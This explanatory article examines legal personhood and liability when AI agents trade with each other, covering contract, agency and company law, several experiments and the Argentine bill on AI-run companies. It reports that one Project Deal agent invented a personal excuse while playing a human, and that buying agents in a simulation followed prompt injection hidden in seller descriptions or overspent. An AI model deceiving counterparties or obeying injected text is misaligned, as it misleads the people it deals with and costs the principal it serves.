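# Legal personhood and liability for AI agents that trade with each other

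## AI agents that trade with each other and the legal terms involved

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Companies and individuals use them to search for goods, negotiate prices, place orders and pay. When the buyer and seller both use agents, a deal can close without any human having read the offer or the acceptance.

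Courts settle disputes between legal persons, meaning the human beings, companies and other bodies that can hold rights and owe duties in their own name. An AI agent is not currently a legal person, so when its deal goes wrong, the injured side has to find a person or company behind the software and show why they should pay. Contract law, the law of agency, tort law and company law each help determine who is liable. Judges and legislators developed these laws with human decision-makers in mind, and lawyers disagree about how far they apply to AI agents.

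### How one transaction works

A retailer might instruct its buying agent to keep the shops supplied with furniture and spend no more than $5,000 on any order. Such an instruction usually reaches the model in a system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before everything else. People can produce one quickly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents traded the belongings of the company's staff, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes, and the answers shaped that person's prompt. The model is supposed to follow a spending limit in its prompt, but a limit that exists only there cannot block a payment that exceeds it.

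The agent works in a loop. The program around the model supplies the instruction, the messages so far and a list of permitted actions. The model picks an action, and the program carries it out and returns the result so that the model can pick the next one. The list can be short. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market built largely at Microsoft, gave its agents five actions: search for a business, send a text message, send an order proposal, send a payment, and receive whatever has arrived. Only the buying agents could search and pay, and only the selling agents could send proposals.

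The retailer's agent finds a furniture seller whose agent handles enquiries. They exchange messages about stock and delivery, and the selling agent proposes 600 chairs at $100 each, $60,000 in all, with $20,000 down. In the Microsoft simulation, a payment message includes the number of the proposal it accepts, so paying also accepts the proposal. Project Deal's agents bargained without such a format, using ordinary sentences until they reached a deal. In both designs, a lawyer would later have to work out which message was the offer and which was the acceptance.

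The buying agent now pays the deposit. An agent could pay with a credential such as a company card number, but this one controls a wallet, which is software that holds the secret keys needed to move digital money. The wallet contains stablecoins, tokens that their issuer designs to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) describes how such a payment works under x402, a standard that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. The agent requests something from a server, which replies with a price, an address to pay and the tokens it accepts. The wallet signs the transfer, which settles on a blockchain (a shared public ledger), and the server grants access, all without anyone opening an account or a human approving anything.

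x402 mostly serves small purchases of data and computing, but a deposit on chairs could move between wallets in the same way. Other standards do other jobs. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) lists four that emerged within a year, each at a different layer of the payment, and one of them, Google's AP2, offers a way to verify that a user authorised the purchase. The retailer uses nothing of the kind. Its wallet holds more than $5,000 and does not enforce the limit, so the $20,000 goes through.

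Records of the trade are kept in several places. The retailer has the prompt and its own agent's log. The selling agent's operator has another log, and a platform that carried the messages may have a third. The blockchain shows two wallet addresses, an amount and a time, but no names.

Several parties can be involved in a trade between agents. The developer made the model or the agent software. The deployer put the agent to work; on the buying side, this is the retailer. A platform may host the messages and decide which sellers appear in a search, and a payment firm may have issued the card or supplied the wallet. The counterparty is the other side of the deal, so the retailer's counterparty is the person or company the selling agent acts for. One company can fill several of these roles. In Project Deal, Anthropic made the model, set up the agents, ran the market and settled the balances,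 which left little room to dispute who was responsible.

### What AI agents have done so far

Project Deal is the closest thing to a working example with real goods. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees, gave each a $100 budget and opened a classified-ads market on Slack. Once trading began, the agents made deals without asking their humans for approval, which Anthropic does not recommend for real deployments. The market ran four times in parallel, and only one run counted. In that run, the agents struck 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, totaling just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person.

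In two of the four runs, Anthropic gave each participant an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $38 when Haiku was the seller's agent and $65 when Opus was, with the same buyer and seller. Yet participants rated both models' deals as equally fair. People who do not notice a bad deal will not complain or sue, so a low number of disputes would be weak evidence that agents' deals were good.

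Some of the experiment's odder results would interest a lawyer more than its averages. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another, while arranging for someone to spend a day with its user's dog, blamed a late reply on moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a human online. In a commercial negotiation, inventing a fact that leads the other side to sign could lead to a lawsuit. The experiment cannot show what happens when someone refuses to deliver, because the participants were coworkers who had volunteered, and their employer had promised that the trades would go ahead.

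In the Microsoft study, Bansal and colleagues simulated strangers who could gain from cheating. They created up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either restaurants or contractors, and gave each an agent. A customer might want certain dishes and live music. If the purchase met every requirement, the customer's score was the value of the order minus the price. If it missed one, the score was minus the price. The better models did fairly well, and with an ideal search tool two of them came close to the best possible total. But agents accepted the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 percent of the time and almost never the third, which gave fast sellers an advantage of ten to thirty times over slow ones.

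The researchers then let businesses cheat in their descriptions with fake awards, made-up reviews, false warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and prompt injection, which is text disguised as system instructions telling the buying agent whom to choose. Prompt injection often diverted every payment to the cheating business when the buyer ran on GPT-4o or either of two small open models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. Qwen3-14b sometimes bought far too much with no apparent criterion, a failure similar to an agent ordering $60,000 of chairs on a $5,000 limit. These models date from 2025 and the rates will have changed, but the kinds of failure still matter because each would raise the question of who pays for the loss.

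An agent has also run a business open to the public, though not successfully. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours and hired the staff, as Stan reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. After Andon Labs told it to look up its rules, Luna recommended dismissing the worker, and humans at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. By September Luna's funds had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to press coverage collected in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

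Luna's suppliers and customers may all have been human, so the shop is not an example of agents trading with each other, but it shows how legal responsibility can be made clear. Andon Labs is the tenant and the formal employer of every worker, so a landlord or employee with a grievance knows exactly whom to sue. The company chose this arrangement, and others could choose differently. Andon Labs has since opened a waitlist for Pion, a system that lets other people hand a business to agents with access to email, banking and a phone.

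Outside such experiments, the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million payments on Coinbase's Base blockchain, as Grigera Naón reported in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026). According to FintecDaily, the total covers payments made through x402 up to September 2026, 87 percent of which were for ten cents or less. It leaves out agents that pay by card, and it may include payments with no AI agent involved, since ordinary scripts can also use x402. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-intelligence firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) found that most of the volume on x402 does not come from agents and that much of it is not commerce. The number of purchases that AI agents decided on is therefore probably well below 138 million, and a $60,000 furniture order is far larger than the typical one.

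### The legal terms

A sale arranged by software is still a sale, and the two main branches of the general law of obligations, contract and tort, could apply to it. Anthropic ended its account of Project Deal by remarking that legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". That is fair as a comment on rules written specially for AI agents, but too strong if it means that no law applies.

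A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. Typically one side makes an offer, the other accepts, and each gives or promises something in return. If one side breaks its promise, the other can claim money, normally enough to leave it as well off as if the promise had been kept.

A tort is a civil wrong that does not depend on any agreement, such as carelessly injuring someone or tricking them into paying. For example, a restaurant that lost trade because of a rival's false food-poisoning warnings in the Microsoft simulation would have to sue in tort, because it would have no contract with the business that spread them.

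"Agent" is also a long-standing legal term for a person who has agreed to act for another and can bind them, such as a sales representative who signs orders for a manufacturer. The person or company the agent acts for is the principal. An AI agent is not a person and cannot consent to legal duties, so it is not an agent in law. Economists use these terms more loosely. When Bansal and colleagues write of principal-agent relationships between users and their software, they mean only that the software works for the users. The retailer is the principal of its buying agent in that sense, but to hold the retailer to the chair order, a court needs a rule of attribution, which treats an act done by a program or a person as the act of someone else.

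Limited liability means that a company's owners do not pay its debts beyond what they put in. Someone who invests $500 in a company that later owes $50,000 can usually lose no more than the $500. Legislatures allow this because it encourages people to invest in ventures they do not control, though it leaves some creditors unpaid. A person or company is judgment-proof if they have too few assets to pay what a court awards. A plaintiff may easily win a case against such a defendant and still collect nothing.

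### The chair order

The retailer's purchase can lead to two disputes. In the first, the seller is ready to deliver and wants the full $60,000, but the retailer objects that it never allowed an order above $5,000. The issue is whether the contract binds the retailer even though the order exceeded its limit. In the second, the chairs never arrive, and the issue is who the retailer can recover its $20,000 deposit from.

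The seller could be any of the following:

- **Seller A** is a solvent firm that uses a selling agent in its ordinary business.
- **Seller B** is a company run by an AI, with $1,000 in assets.
- **Seller C** is an AI agent with no identifiable owner.

In each case, the selling agent could have sent an identical proposal, and the retailer's agent could have paid in the same way. The retailer may discover the difference only when someone there notices that the chairs are late and tries to work out whom to claim against. For any act of an AI agent, the questions are therefore whether there is someone to sue, whether a rule makes them liable, and whether there is anything to collect.

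## What it means to be a legal person

A legal person is a subject of legal rights and duties, according to the classic definition that the American lawyer John Chipman Gray wrote in 1909. A court can order a legal person to deliver 600 chairs or return $20,000, but it cannot give that order to a program. The law professor Lawrence Solum explained in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) that the bundle of rights and duties varies. A company has a different bundle from a human being, though both can usually own property, sue and be sued.

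The table gives the usual position in countries such as the United States and Britain, where the details vary.

| Capacity | Adult | Child | Company | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own property | Yes | Yes, often with a guardian managing it | Yes | No |
| Make contracts | Yes | Some, and the child can cancel many of them | Yes | No |
| Sue | Yes | Through an adult | Yes | No |
| Face a lawsuit | Yes | Yes, with an adult conducting the defence | Yes | No |
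| Owe duties | Yes | Yes, with allowance for age | Yes | No |
| Face punishment | Yes | Above a minimum age | Fines or closure, but not prison | No |

A child can hold a right without being able to exercise it. A ten-year-old who inherits a house owns it, but a guardian decides whether to sell it. An AI agent is in nearly the reverse position. It can negotiate for chairs and pay for them, but it cannot legally own them. If the order produced a contract, the parties are the retailer and Seller A, and neither AI agent has any legal obligation to anyone.

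### What personhood does not imply

An entity has moral status if it matters for its own sake, and the law can grant personhood to entities without it. American companies have constitutional rights, including free speech, but Solum noted that this doesn't require anyone to conclude that they have equivalent moral rights. Moral status also doesn't guarantee legal personhood. Enslaved people had the same moral claims as anyone else, but for centuries courts refused to enforce them.

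Legal personhood does not depend on consciousness. Companies are legal persons despite having no experiences, and being able to feel pain does not make a dog one. Lawmakers could make an AI system a legal person without deciding whether it feels anything, and an AI system that turned out to be conscious would not automatically become one.

Citizenship is narrower than personhood. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution protects certain privileges that only citizens can claim, which excludes companies. Its guarantees of due process and equal protection cover all persons, including companies. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had made a humanoid robot called Sophia a citizen, but there is no sign that this gave the robot any power to own property or go to court.

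People can also act for someone else without full legal capacity. A 16-year-old shop assistant can sell goods on behalf of the shop's owner, even though the assistant could cancel many contracts they made for themselves. A rule that an AI agent's order binds the retailer would therefore not make the agent a legal person.

*Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026), an essay for a think tank that opposes AI personhood, distinguishes "thin" legal personhood, the power to own, contract and sue, from a "thick" version that adds political rights such as voting and free speech. Trading would require only the thin version. But the essay classes companies as thin legal persons, and American companies already have free speech rights, so an entity that starts with thin personhood can later gain political rights.

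### Why a company counts as a person

Companies are the nearest precedent for treating something other than a human being as a legal person. Lawyers have long disagreed about why a company counts as a legal person, and their answers have different consequences for a company with no people in it.

On one view, the state grants legal personhood. In 1819 the US Supreme Court described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law" (quoted in *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang, 2026). If so, a legislature can attach whatever conditions it likes. It could allow a company with no people in it, or require at least one shareholder.

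Gray thought instead that talk of a company was shorthand for relations among its shareholders, managers and others. Saying that a company owes $60,000 is then a summary of who must pay whom, and from which assets. Solum argued similarly that corporate rights are weak support for AI rights, because human shareholders bear the loss when a government seizes a company's property. If a company has no shareholders or managers, the shorthand describes nobody, and the case for treating the company as a person disappears.

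A third school, associated with the German jurist Otto von Gierke, regards an organised group as a real entity with purposes and decisions that do not belong to any single member. Whether a company with no people in it could qualify depends on what makes the group real. If it is people's commitment to a shared project, the company loses its claim to personhood when the last of them leaves. If it is a stable way of making decisions, an AI system might supply one.

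Judges rarely need to choose between these theories. The philosopher John Dewey observed in 1926 that lawyers had used each of them to support opposite results. A judge hearing a claim against Seller B would check whether the company is on the register and what the company statute provides. The theories matter more to a legislature considering whether to let companies exist without people.

### Kurki's bundle theory

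In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), the legal philosopher Visa Kurki argues that Gray's definition covers too much. Suppose a legislature bans cruelty to household robots because it worries that they feel pain. If the robots matter for their own sake, the ban gives them a right, which makes them legal persons under Gray's definition. But animals have similar protection today, and slaves had some in the past, yet lawyers classify neither as legal persons.

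Kurki treats personhood as a cluster of elements, such as protection from being killed, freedom from being owned, the ability to hold property and make contracts, and liability for wrongs. A passive legal person, such as an infant, mainly receives protection, while an active one performs legal acts or is held responsible for them. Passive personhood requires that the holder matter for its own sake, which an AI system may never do, but active personhood can depend only on what the holder does. An AI system would not have to understand a contract as a human does, provided that its trading partners could rely on it to adjust its behaviour after agreeing to one.

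For AI systems in commerce, Kurki asks how separate their assets and debts are from the owner's, and how independently they can act. A legal platform, meaning a named set of rights and debts, helps to explain separateness. If Mary founds Mary Inc., she controls two platforms, and the company's creditors cannot normally take her house. An investment bank's trading program has no platform of its own, because it makes every trade in the bank's name and with the bank's money. An AI-run subsidiary would be partly separate. Its creditors could not reach the bank's other assets, but the bank could close it, and if the bank went bankrupt, the bank's creditors could reach the subsidiary's assets. Separation is complete only when neither side's creditors can reach the other's assets and nobody can undo the arrangement.

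Independence depends on whether someone else can intervene in an agent's decisions. A teenager's savings may be entirely separate from her father's, yet he can control how she spends them. An AI system running a bank's subsidiary would be dependent if a board could cancel its large trades afterwards, and independent if the bank had given up all power to intervene in individual trades.

The retailer's buying agent has no separate platform, so any debt from the chair order belongs to the retailer. The retailer bears the full $60,000 if the agent counts as a tool, but may have a defence if it counts as a representative with limited authority. Seller B's platform is separate from its owners', so the retailer may find only $1,000 there. Seller C has no platform because there is no legal name in which its debts could accumulate.

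Company registers and courts treat a one-person company as a legal person, but Kurki regards it as merely a second platform for its owner. On Kurki's account, an AI system that runs such a company is not a legal person either, because the owner can end the arrangement at any time. The AI system would become one if the owner could withdraw for good and leave it in control, which the law professor Shawn Bayern claims is possible under American company law. Kurki accepts that result but suspects that it would be a moral error for a legal system to allow it. A claimant deciding whom to sue should follow the registers and courts, and can use Kurki's scheme to work out whose money is at risk and who could have stopped the deal.

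### The Roman slave with a fund

Roman law treated slaves as property but let them trade. A master could set aside a fund, called the peculium, for a slave to manage. The slave could buy and sell with it. The master owned whatever the slave acquired and could take the fund back at will.

An unpaid creditor sued the master. According to Mukherjee and Chang, the master was liable for the whole debt if he had ordered the transaction. If the slave had just been managing a fund the master gave him, the master was liable only up to the fund's value. Suppose a Roman retailer had given a slave a fund worth $30,000 in today's money, and the slave had agreed to pay $60,000 for chairs. The seller could recover the full price if the retailer had ordered the purchase, and otherwise at most $30,000. The master could also deduct whatever the slave owed him before paying anyone else, so it was hard for outsiders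 to know how much was available.

The peculium counts against equating legal personhood with the ability to trade, because slaves made deals that courts enforced against their masters. Kurki compares an AI-run subsidiary to a peculium, or better still to a slave who directs a company that the master owns. The comparison covers only who is liable for debts, since a slave was a human being whose moral claims Roman law ignored. It also does not fit the retailer's wallet. Roman law capped the master's liability at the value of the peculium, but no general rule today caps a deployer's liability at the balance of the wallet its AI agent controls.

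### The Whanganui River

In 2017, New Zealand's Parliament settled long-standing Māori claims over the Whanganui River by declaring the river system a legal person, named Te Awa Tupua, with all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities that status carries. Because the river cannot act for itself, two people act on its behalf, one nominated by the Crown and one by the tribes with interests in the river. The Crown also transferred its parts of the riverbed to Te Awa Tupua and provided a fund of NZ$30 million for the river's health.

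Kurki denies that a body of water can be a legal person, whatever a legislature declares, because water does not matter for its own sake and so cannot hold a claim against anyone. That may be right philosophically, but a contractor owed money by Te Awa Tupua (the Whanganui River in New Zealand) would still name it as the defendant, and its two representatives would have to respond.

This arrangement works because Parliament supplied people to act and assets to use along with the legal status. If a legislature declared AI systems to be legal persons and did nothing else, the retailer could name Seller C on a claim form but would still not know where to send the form or what it could collect.

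### An AI system as trustee

A trustee holds and manages property for someone else's benefit. Solum imagined an AI system taking over this work in three stages. At first, the program invests the money and pays the beneficiaries while a human trustee checks its work. Then it becomes a better investor than humans, people setting up trusts require the trustee to follow its advice, and one human can handle tens of thousands of trusts. Finally, someone names the program itself as trustee to save the human's fee or avoid the risk of embezzlement.

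One objection is that the program could not take responsibility. A trustee who invests carelessly must repay the loss, and a program has no assets. Solum replied that it could carry insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human. But insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and nobody can jail a program. Solum answered that the trustee program in this example could not steal, so there was nothing to deter, although a more capable system might commit crimes on its own initiative. That exception is now the more important case, because a trustee program that made up facts, as one agent in Project Deal did, could mislead beneficiaries without anyone having programmed it to.

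Another objection is that a program may lack the judgment a trustee needs. Solum borrowed the example of a trust required to invest in Imperial Russian government bonds, which a revolution then makes worthless. A good trustee would notice and seek permission to invest elsewhere. Trustees must also be fair to both the person who receives income now and the one who will inherit the capital, and decide when to settle a lawsuit. A trust could avoid some of these problems by leaving difficult decisions to a human. Critics might then call that human the real trustee, but Solum thought it strange to say this of someone who had no part in running the thousands of trusts that the program handled without trouble.

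Solum concluded that an AI trustee would need broad competence, because trust law has no separate class of trustees for simple trusts. No program came close to that in 1992. Today's models can do much more of the job, but unevenly. The shop agent Luna, for example, lost track of its own attendance policy. The American rules that Solum consulted allow human beings, government bodies and corporations to serve as trustees, so even a fully competent program could not serve unless the law changed.

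### The circularity objection

Courts have sometimes reasoned both that an organisation is a legal person because it can sue and be sued, and that only a legal person can sue and be sued. The law professor Nadia Banteka calls this circular. The reasoning can't help a judge decide whether a new kind of entity, such as an AI agent, is a legal person, because the entity has neither the status nor the right to sue until someone grants one of them.

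Courts can avoid this circular reasoning if they start from a power that a statute has already granted. In the *Taff Vale* case of 1901, Britain's highest court let a railway company sue a trade union that Parliament had never incorporated. Parliament had allowed unions to own property and act through agents, and the judges inferred that a body with those powers should answer for the harm it caused. If a legislature allowed AI systems to hold money in their own names, a court could use similar reasoning to let creditors sue them.

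The bundle theory also makes the objection less serious, because lawmakers can debate the reasons for granting each capacity without first agreeing on the label. The theory does not specify which capacity to grant first, or how many are enough to make a legal person.

### The position in late 2026

No jurisdiction appears to treat an AI system as a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang say current law treats AI as property, without rights or duties. They cite a 2022 US appeals court ruling that only a human being can be an inventor under patent law, and Idaho and Utah statutes that rule out AI personhood. The European Parliament's 2017 suggestion of an "electronic person" status did not become law. An abstract by Claudio Zucca, posted on Legal Theory Blog in November 2026 as *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, still referred to AI personhood as something proposed.

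Argentina may come closest, with a bill its government sent to Congress in May 2026 to create "non-human corporations", which AI agents could run and which would not need human shareholders. Even the most autonomous version would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation (The Next Web, *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, 2026). After criticism, the government decided in August to change the part on automated companies (El Día, *Reformar las reformas*, 2026). It was still a bill on 27 September, when experts described it as a leap unprecedented worldwide (ABC Color, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, 2026).

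That article describes the bill as giving legal personality to AI. But according to The Next Web's account of the draft, the corporation would sign the contracts and hold the assets. If Seller B were a corporation of this kind, the retailer would sue it by its registered name, and the claim would survive even if the company replaced the model that agreed to sell the chairs.

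## When an agent's agreement binds the person behind it

When Seller A demands its $60,000, the retailer can object that nobody there approved the order and that its agent broke the $5,000 limit. Under the statutes on electronic contracts, the lack of human approval is a weak defence. The spending limit may be a better one. A court could treat the program as a tool and its output as the retailer's own act, or it could apply the rules for human representatives, who can bind the retailer only within limits.

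### How two programs can make a contract

Courts usually judge agreement by words and conduct rather than private intentions. If a reasonable seller would think the buyer had accepted, the buyer normally has. Someone who signs an order form without reading it, for example, usually has to honour it. An AI agent can therefore meet most of contract law's requirements by sending the right messages.

Seller A's catalogue does not normally commit it to anything, because a seller with 600 chairs does not mean to promise them to every visitor. Article 11 of the *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007), from UNCITRAL, the UN commission that drafts rules for international trade, contains the same presumption. The selling agent then sends the retailer's agent alone a proposal that is definite enough to be an offer, because it fixes the goods,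 the quantity and the price. The retailer's agent accepts by paying the deposit under that proposal's number.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract made between programs solely because no human reviewed what the programs did. The convention has been in force since March 2013, according to UNCITRAL, but it covers only parties in different countries and excludes purchases for personal or household use.

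If the retailer and Seller A are both American, the main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the states from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's guide *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 (enacted in Massachusetts, for example, as the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*) allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or what terms they reached. The drafters had in mind a carmaker's computer that orders parts and a supplier's computer that confirms the order. They answered the objection that a machine cannot intend to make a contract by saying that the intention comes from the way people program and use it.

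American law also generally requires a signed record for a sale of goods worth $500 or more. Under section 9, if a company's computer issues a purchase order bearing the company's name, both the order and the signature count as the company's.

Congress passed a similar but conditional rule in the E-SIGN Act of 2000. Under the U.S. Code (2011), a court cannot deny a contract legal effect just because it involved electronic agents, so long as their actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not define when an action is attributable, so courts have to rely mainly on state law.

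All these rules assume a person on each side. The U.S. Code defines a transaction as taking place between two or more persons, and its definition of a person covers individuals, companies and other legal or commercial entities but does not mention software. If no person is behind Seller C, its deals may not count as transactions that the statute protects.

### Whose contract it is

UNCITRAL addressed attribution in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024. A model law is a text for legislatures to copy and has no force in a country that has not enacted it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the Model Law with a guide to each article.

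Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute their systems' actions, for instance by accepting a marketplace's rules. Without such an agreement, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Suppose the retailer rents its buying agent from a software company. The software company runs the servers, but the retailer gave the agent its task, set the limit and would receive the chairs. The order is therefore the retailer's, even though none of its staff knew about it.

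The retailer cannot avoid attribution under article 7 merely because the outcome was unexpected. But attribution settles only whose act the order was, so the retailer can still argue that the law of mistake lets it cancel, as someone who had mistyped an order might. The Uniform Act works similarly. Section 9 attributes a record to a person if it was that person's act, including an act done through an electronic agent, and other law determines the consequences. If a hacker had sent the order, it would not be the retailer's act, and the retailer could use evidence from its security systems to show this.

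Legislatures can also choose to enact article 8 of the model law, which deals with unexpected actions. Under that article, Seller A could not rely on the order if both the retailer could not reasonably have expected it and Seller A knew, or ought to have known, that the retailer did not expect it. The retailer would struggle to meet the first condition, because overspending is a known risk with AI agents and it relied only on a prompt to prevent it. It would fail the second, because an order for 600 chairs at an ordinary price, from a retailer with several shops, would not look like a mistake to a seller.

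### The tool theory

On the tool theory, the retailer placed the order itself, using software. The reasoning behind the Uniform Act was that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results, since a tool has no will of its own. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* compared programs with typewriters, calculators and fax machines. If a program malfunctions in a way neither its designer nor its user anticipated, agency law treats the user like someone whose fax machine went wrong. An employer may escape liability when an employee pursues their own business, but DeMott did not think a malfunctioning program was comparable.

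The $5,000 limit is then a private instruction to a tool and doesn't affect Seller A's rights, so the contract binds the retailer at $60,000. If the retailer refuses delivery, though, it may not have to pay the full price. Suppose Seller A can resell the chairs for $48,000. It has then lost $12,000, and because it already holds a $20,000 deposit, it would owe the retailer about $8,000, leaving aside Seller A's expenses.

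The retailer could argue that if intention comes from programming and use, as the drafters reasoned, then it did not intend this order, because its agent's programming included an instruction not to place it. Seller A could reply that use counts too, and that the retailer gave its agent a well-funded wallet and deployed it to buy. Seller A has the better argument, because it could see the agent's messages and payment but not the prompt, and contract law protects reasonable reliance on what is visible.

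A more serious difficulty is that the drafters assumed programs that could act only within preset instructions. They thought AI might one day let a computer learn from experience and devise new instructions, and said courts could then interpret "electronic agent" accordingly, but they did not say what a court should conclude. UNCITRAL made almost the same prediction in its notes to the 2005 convention. Current AI agents fit part of this description, since a model picks steps that nobody programmed.

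Most of the later texts still keep the tool theory. The model law expressly covers systems that do not behave deterministically, but UNCITRAL's guide to it still describes automated systems as tools without an independent will or legal personality. DeMott returned to the subject in a 2026 article. According to Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, DeMott regards agentic AI as an instrument that a developer creates and a user deploys, but not as the legal agent of either. Mik concludes that the software's ability to work independently is legally irrelevant.

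### Why a program is not an agent in law

DeMott's opinion carries particular weight because she was the main drafter of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that judges often follow. It defines agency as a relationship in which the principal shows that it wants the agent to act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent consents. Both must be legal persons, so DeMott excludes programs.

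Agency law depends on the duties that a legal agent owes. A human buyer who ignores a spending limit may have to compensate the employer. If the employer is not bound by the purchase, the buyer usually has to compensate the seller, because someone who claims to act for another impliedly promises that they have permission. A program cannot compensate either of them. If a court let the retailer off because its program lacked authority, Seller A would have nobody to claim against.

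UNCITRAL also considered that principles limiting liability for a sales agent's faulty behaviour could not apply to a computer system, and that the person on whose behalf the computer was programmed should ultimately be responsible for its messages. It accepted that an error nobody could reasonably have anticipated might call for a less strict rule, but left that to national courts. Article 8 of the model law later made that idea an optional provision.

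If a junior employee had set up the buying agent without permission, its order would be the employee's act, and a court would then ask whether the employee had authority to commit the retailer. The model law leaves that question to the ordinary law of agency.

### Borrowing the agency rules anyway

A court could decide that a program is not an agent in law and still apply some agency rules to it by analogy. A business that hires a human buyer with a $5,000 limit has some protection if the buyer exceeds it. It may seem unfair to deny that protection to a business that gives the same instruction to software that can read and usually follow it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that lawyers and computer scientists both worry about incomplete instructions and about an agent doing more than its principal wanted, but that computer scientists have given less thought to loyalty and to the third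 parties who deal with an agent.

Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes its principal wants, based on what the principal has communicated. For an AI agent, a court might use the most reasonable reading of the prompt in place of the agent's belief. Read that way, the prompt gave the retailer's agent no actual authority to spend $60,000.

Seller A would have to rely on apparent authority instead. According to Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, this arises when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority and the belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations". An agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have authority. DeMott discusses two American cases that show its limits.

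In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company hired singers for recitals that compared live singing with its recordings. It had told its agent to offer pay that depended on each recital's revenue. The agent instead promised unconditional pay, which was normal for recitals, and the singers did not know about the restriction. The court held the company to the agent's promise because the singers could reasonably assume that someone in the agent's position had the authority to make it.

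In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a railway company sold scrap railcars to a man who used an email address at Recovery Express. His cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and the railway company sued Recovery Express and lost. By giving him the address, Recovery Express had shown some connection to him, but not that he could buy railcars on its behalf. The court observed that otherwise even a night watchman with a company email address could bind the company to the same contracts as its president.

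If the retailer had registered its program on a marketplace as its purchasing agent, the chair order would resemble *Kidd*, and the secret limit would not help the retailer. If the program had written from the retailer's email domain and introduced itself as the buyer, the order would be closer to *CSX*. The deposit helps Seller A only slightly, because it shows that the program could spend $20,000, which a thief's program could also do with a stolen wallet.

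The retailer might still be liable through estoppel if it had carelessly led Seller A to believe the program had authority and Seller A had relied on that belief, for example by making the chairs to order. Otherwise there would be no contract, and Seller A would keep the chairs and normally have to return the deposit.

The retailer could also approve the order afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. It can do this expressly or by its conduct, but it has to know the important facts. The retailer has probably ratified the order if a manager reads it, sees the price and asks for delivery on Friday, but it has not if its accounting software merely records a $20,000 payment that no one looks at. The retailer cannot approve only part of the deal and keep 50 chairs for $5,000. On the tool theory it does not need to ratify anything, because the order was its own from the start, though it could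 lose the chance to cancel for mistake if it accepts the chairs.

Borrowing these rules would allow abuse. DeMott points out that a principal who regrets a deal may falsely deny having authorised it. With an AI agent, the main evidence of authority is a prompt in the principal's own files. If the price of chairs fell after the order, the retailer might be tempted to add a spending limit to the prompt and claim it had been there all along. The tool theory removes that temptation and puts the loss on the party that chose the software and could have restricted it.

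The restriction can be technical instead of legal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Riedl, 2025) uses agency law to identify what could go wrong and software design to remedy it. Riedl argues that common software architectures can control a program differently from, and arguably better than, the legal rules that discipline a human agent. The retailer could have used a wallet that rejected any payment for an order above $5,000. Since the deposit was also the acceptance, blocking it would have prevented the contract.

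### When the seller knew, cheated or dealt with a consumer

The choice of theory matters most when Seller A is innocent and does not know about the limit. On other facts, the theories often lead to more similar results.

| Facts | If the program is a tool | If agency rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Seller A did not know of the limit | The contract binds the retailer | It binds the retailer only with apparent authority, estoppel or ratification |
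| Seller A knew of the limit | The retailer can probably escape | The contract does not bind the retailer unless it ratifies |
| Seller A's agent manipulated the buying agent | The retailer can probably cancel | Seller A can hardly rely on an appearance it created itself |
| A consumer mistyped an order and had no chance to correct it | The consumer can cancel under certain conditions | The same, because authority is not in dispute |

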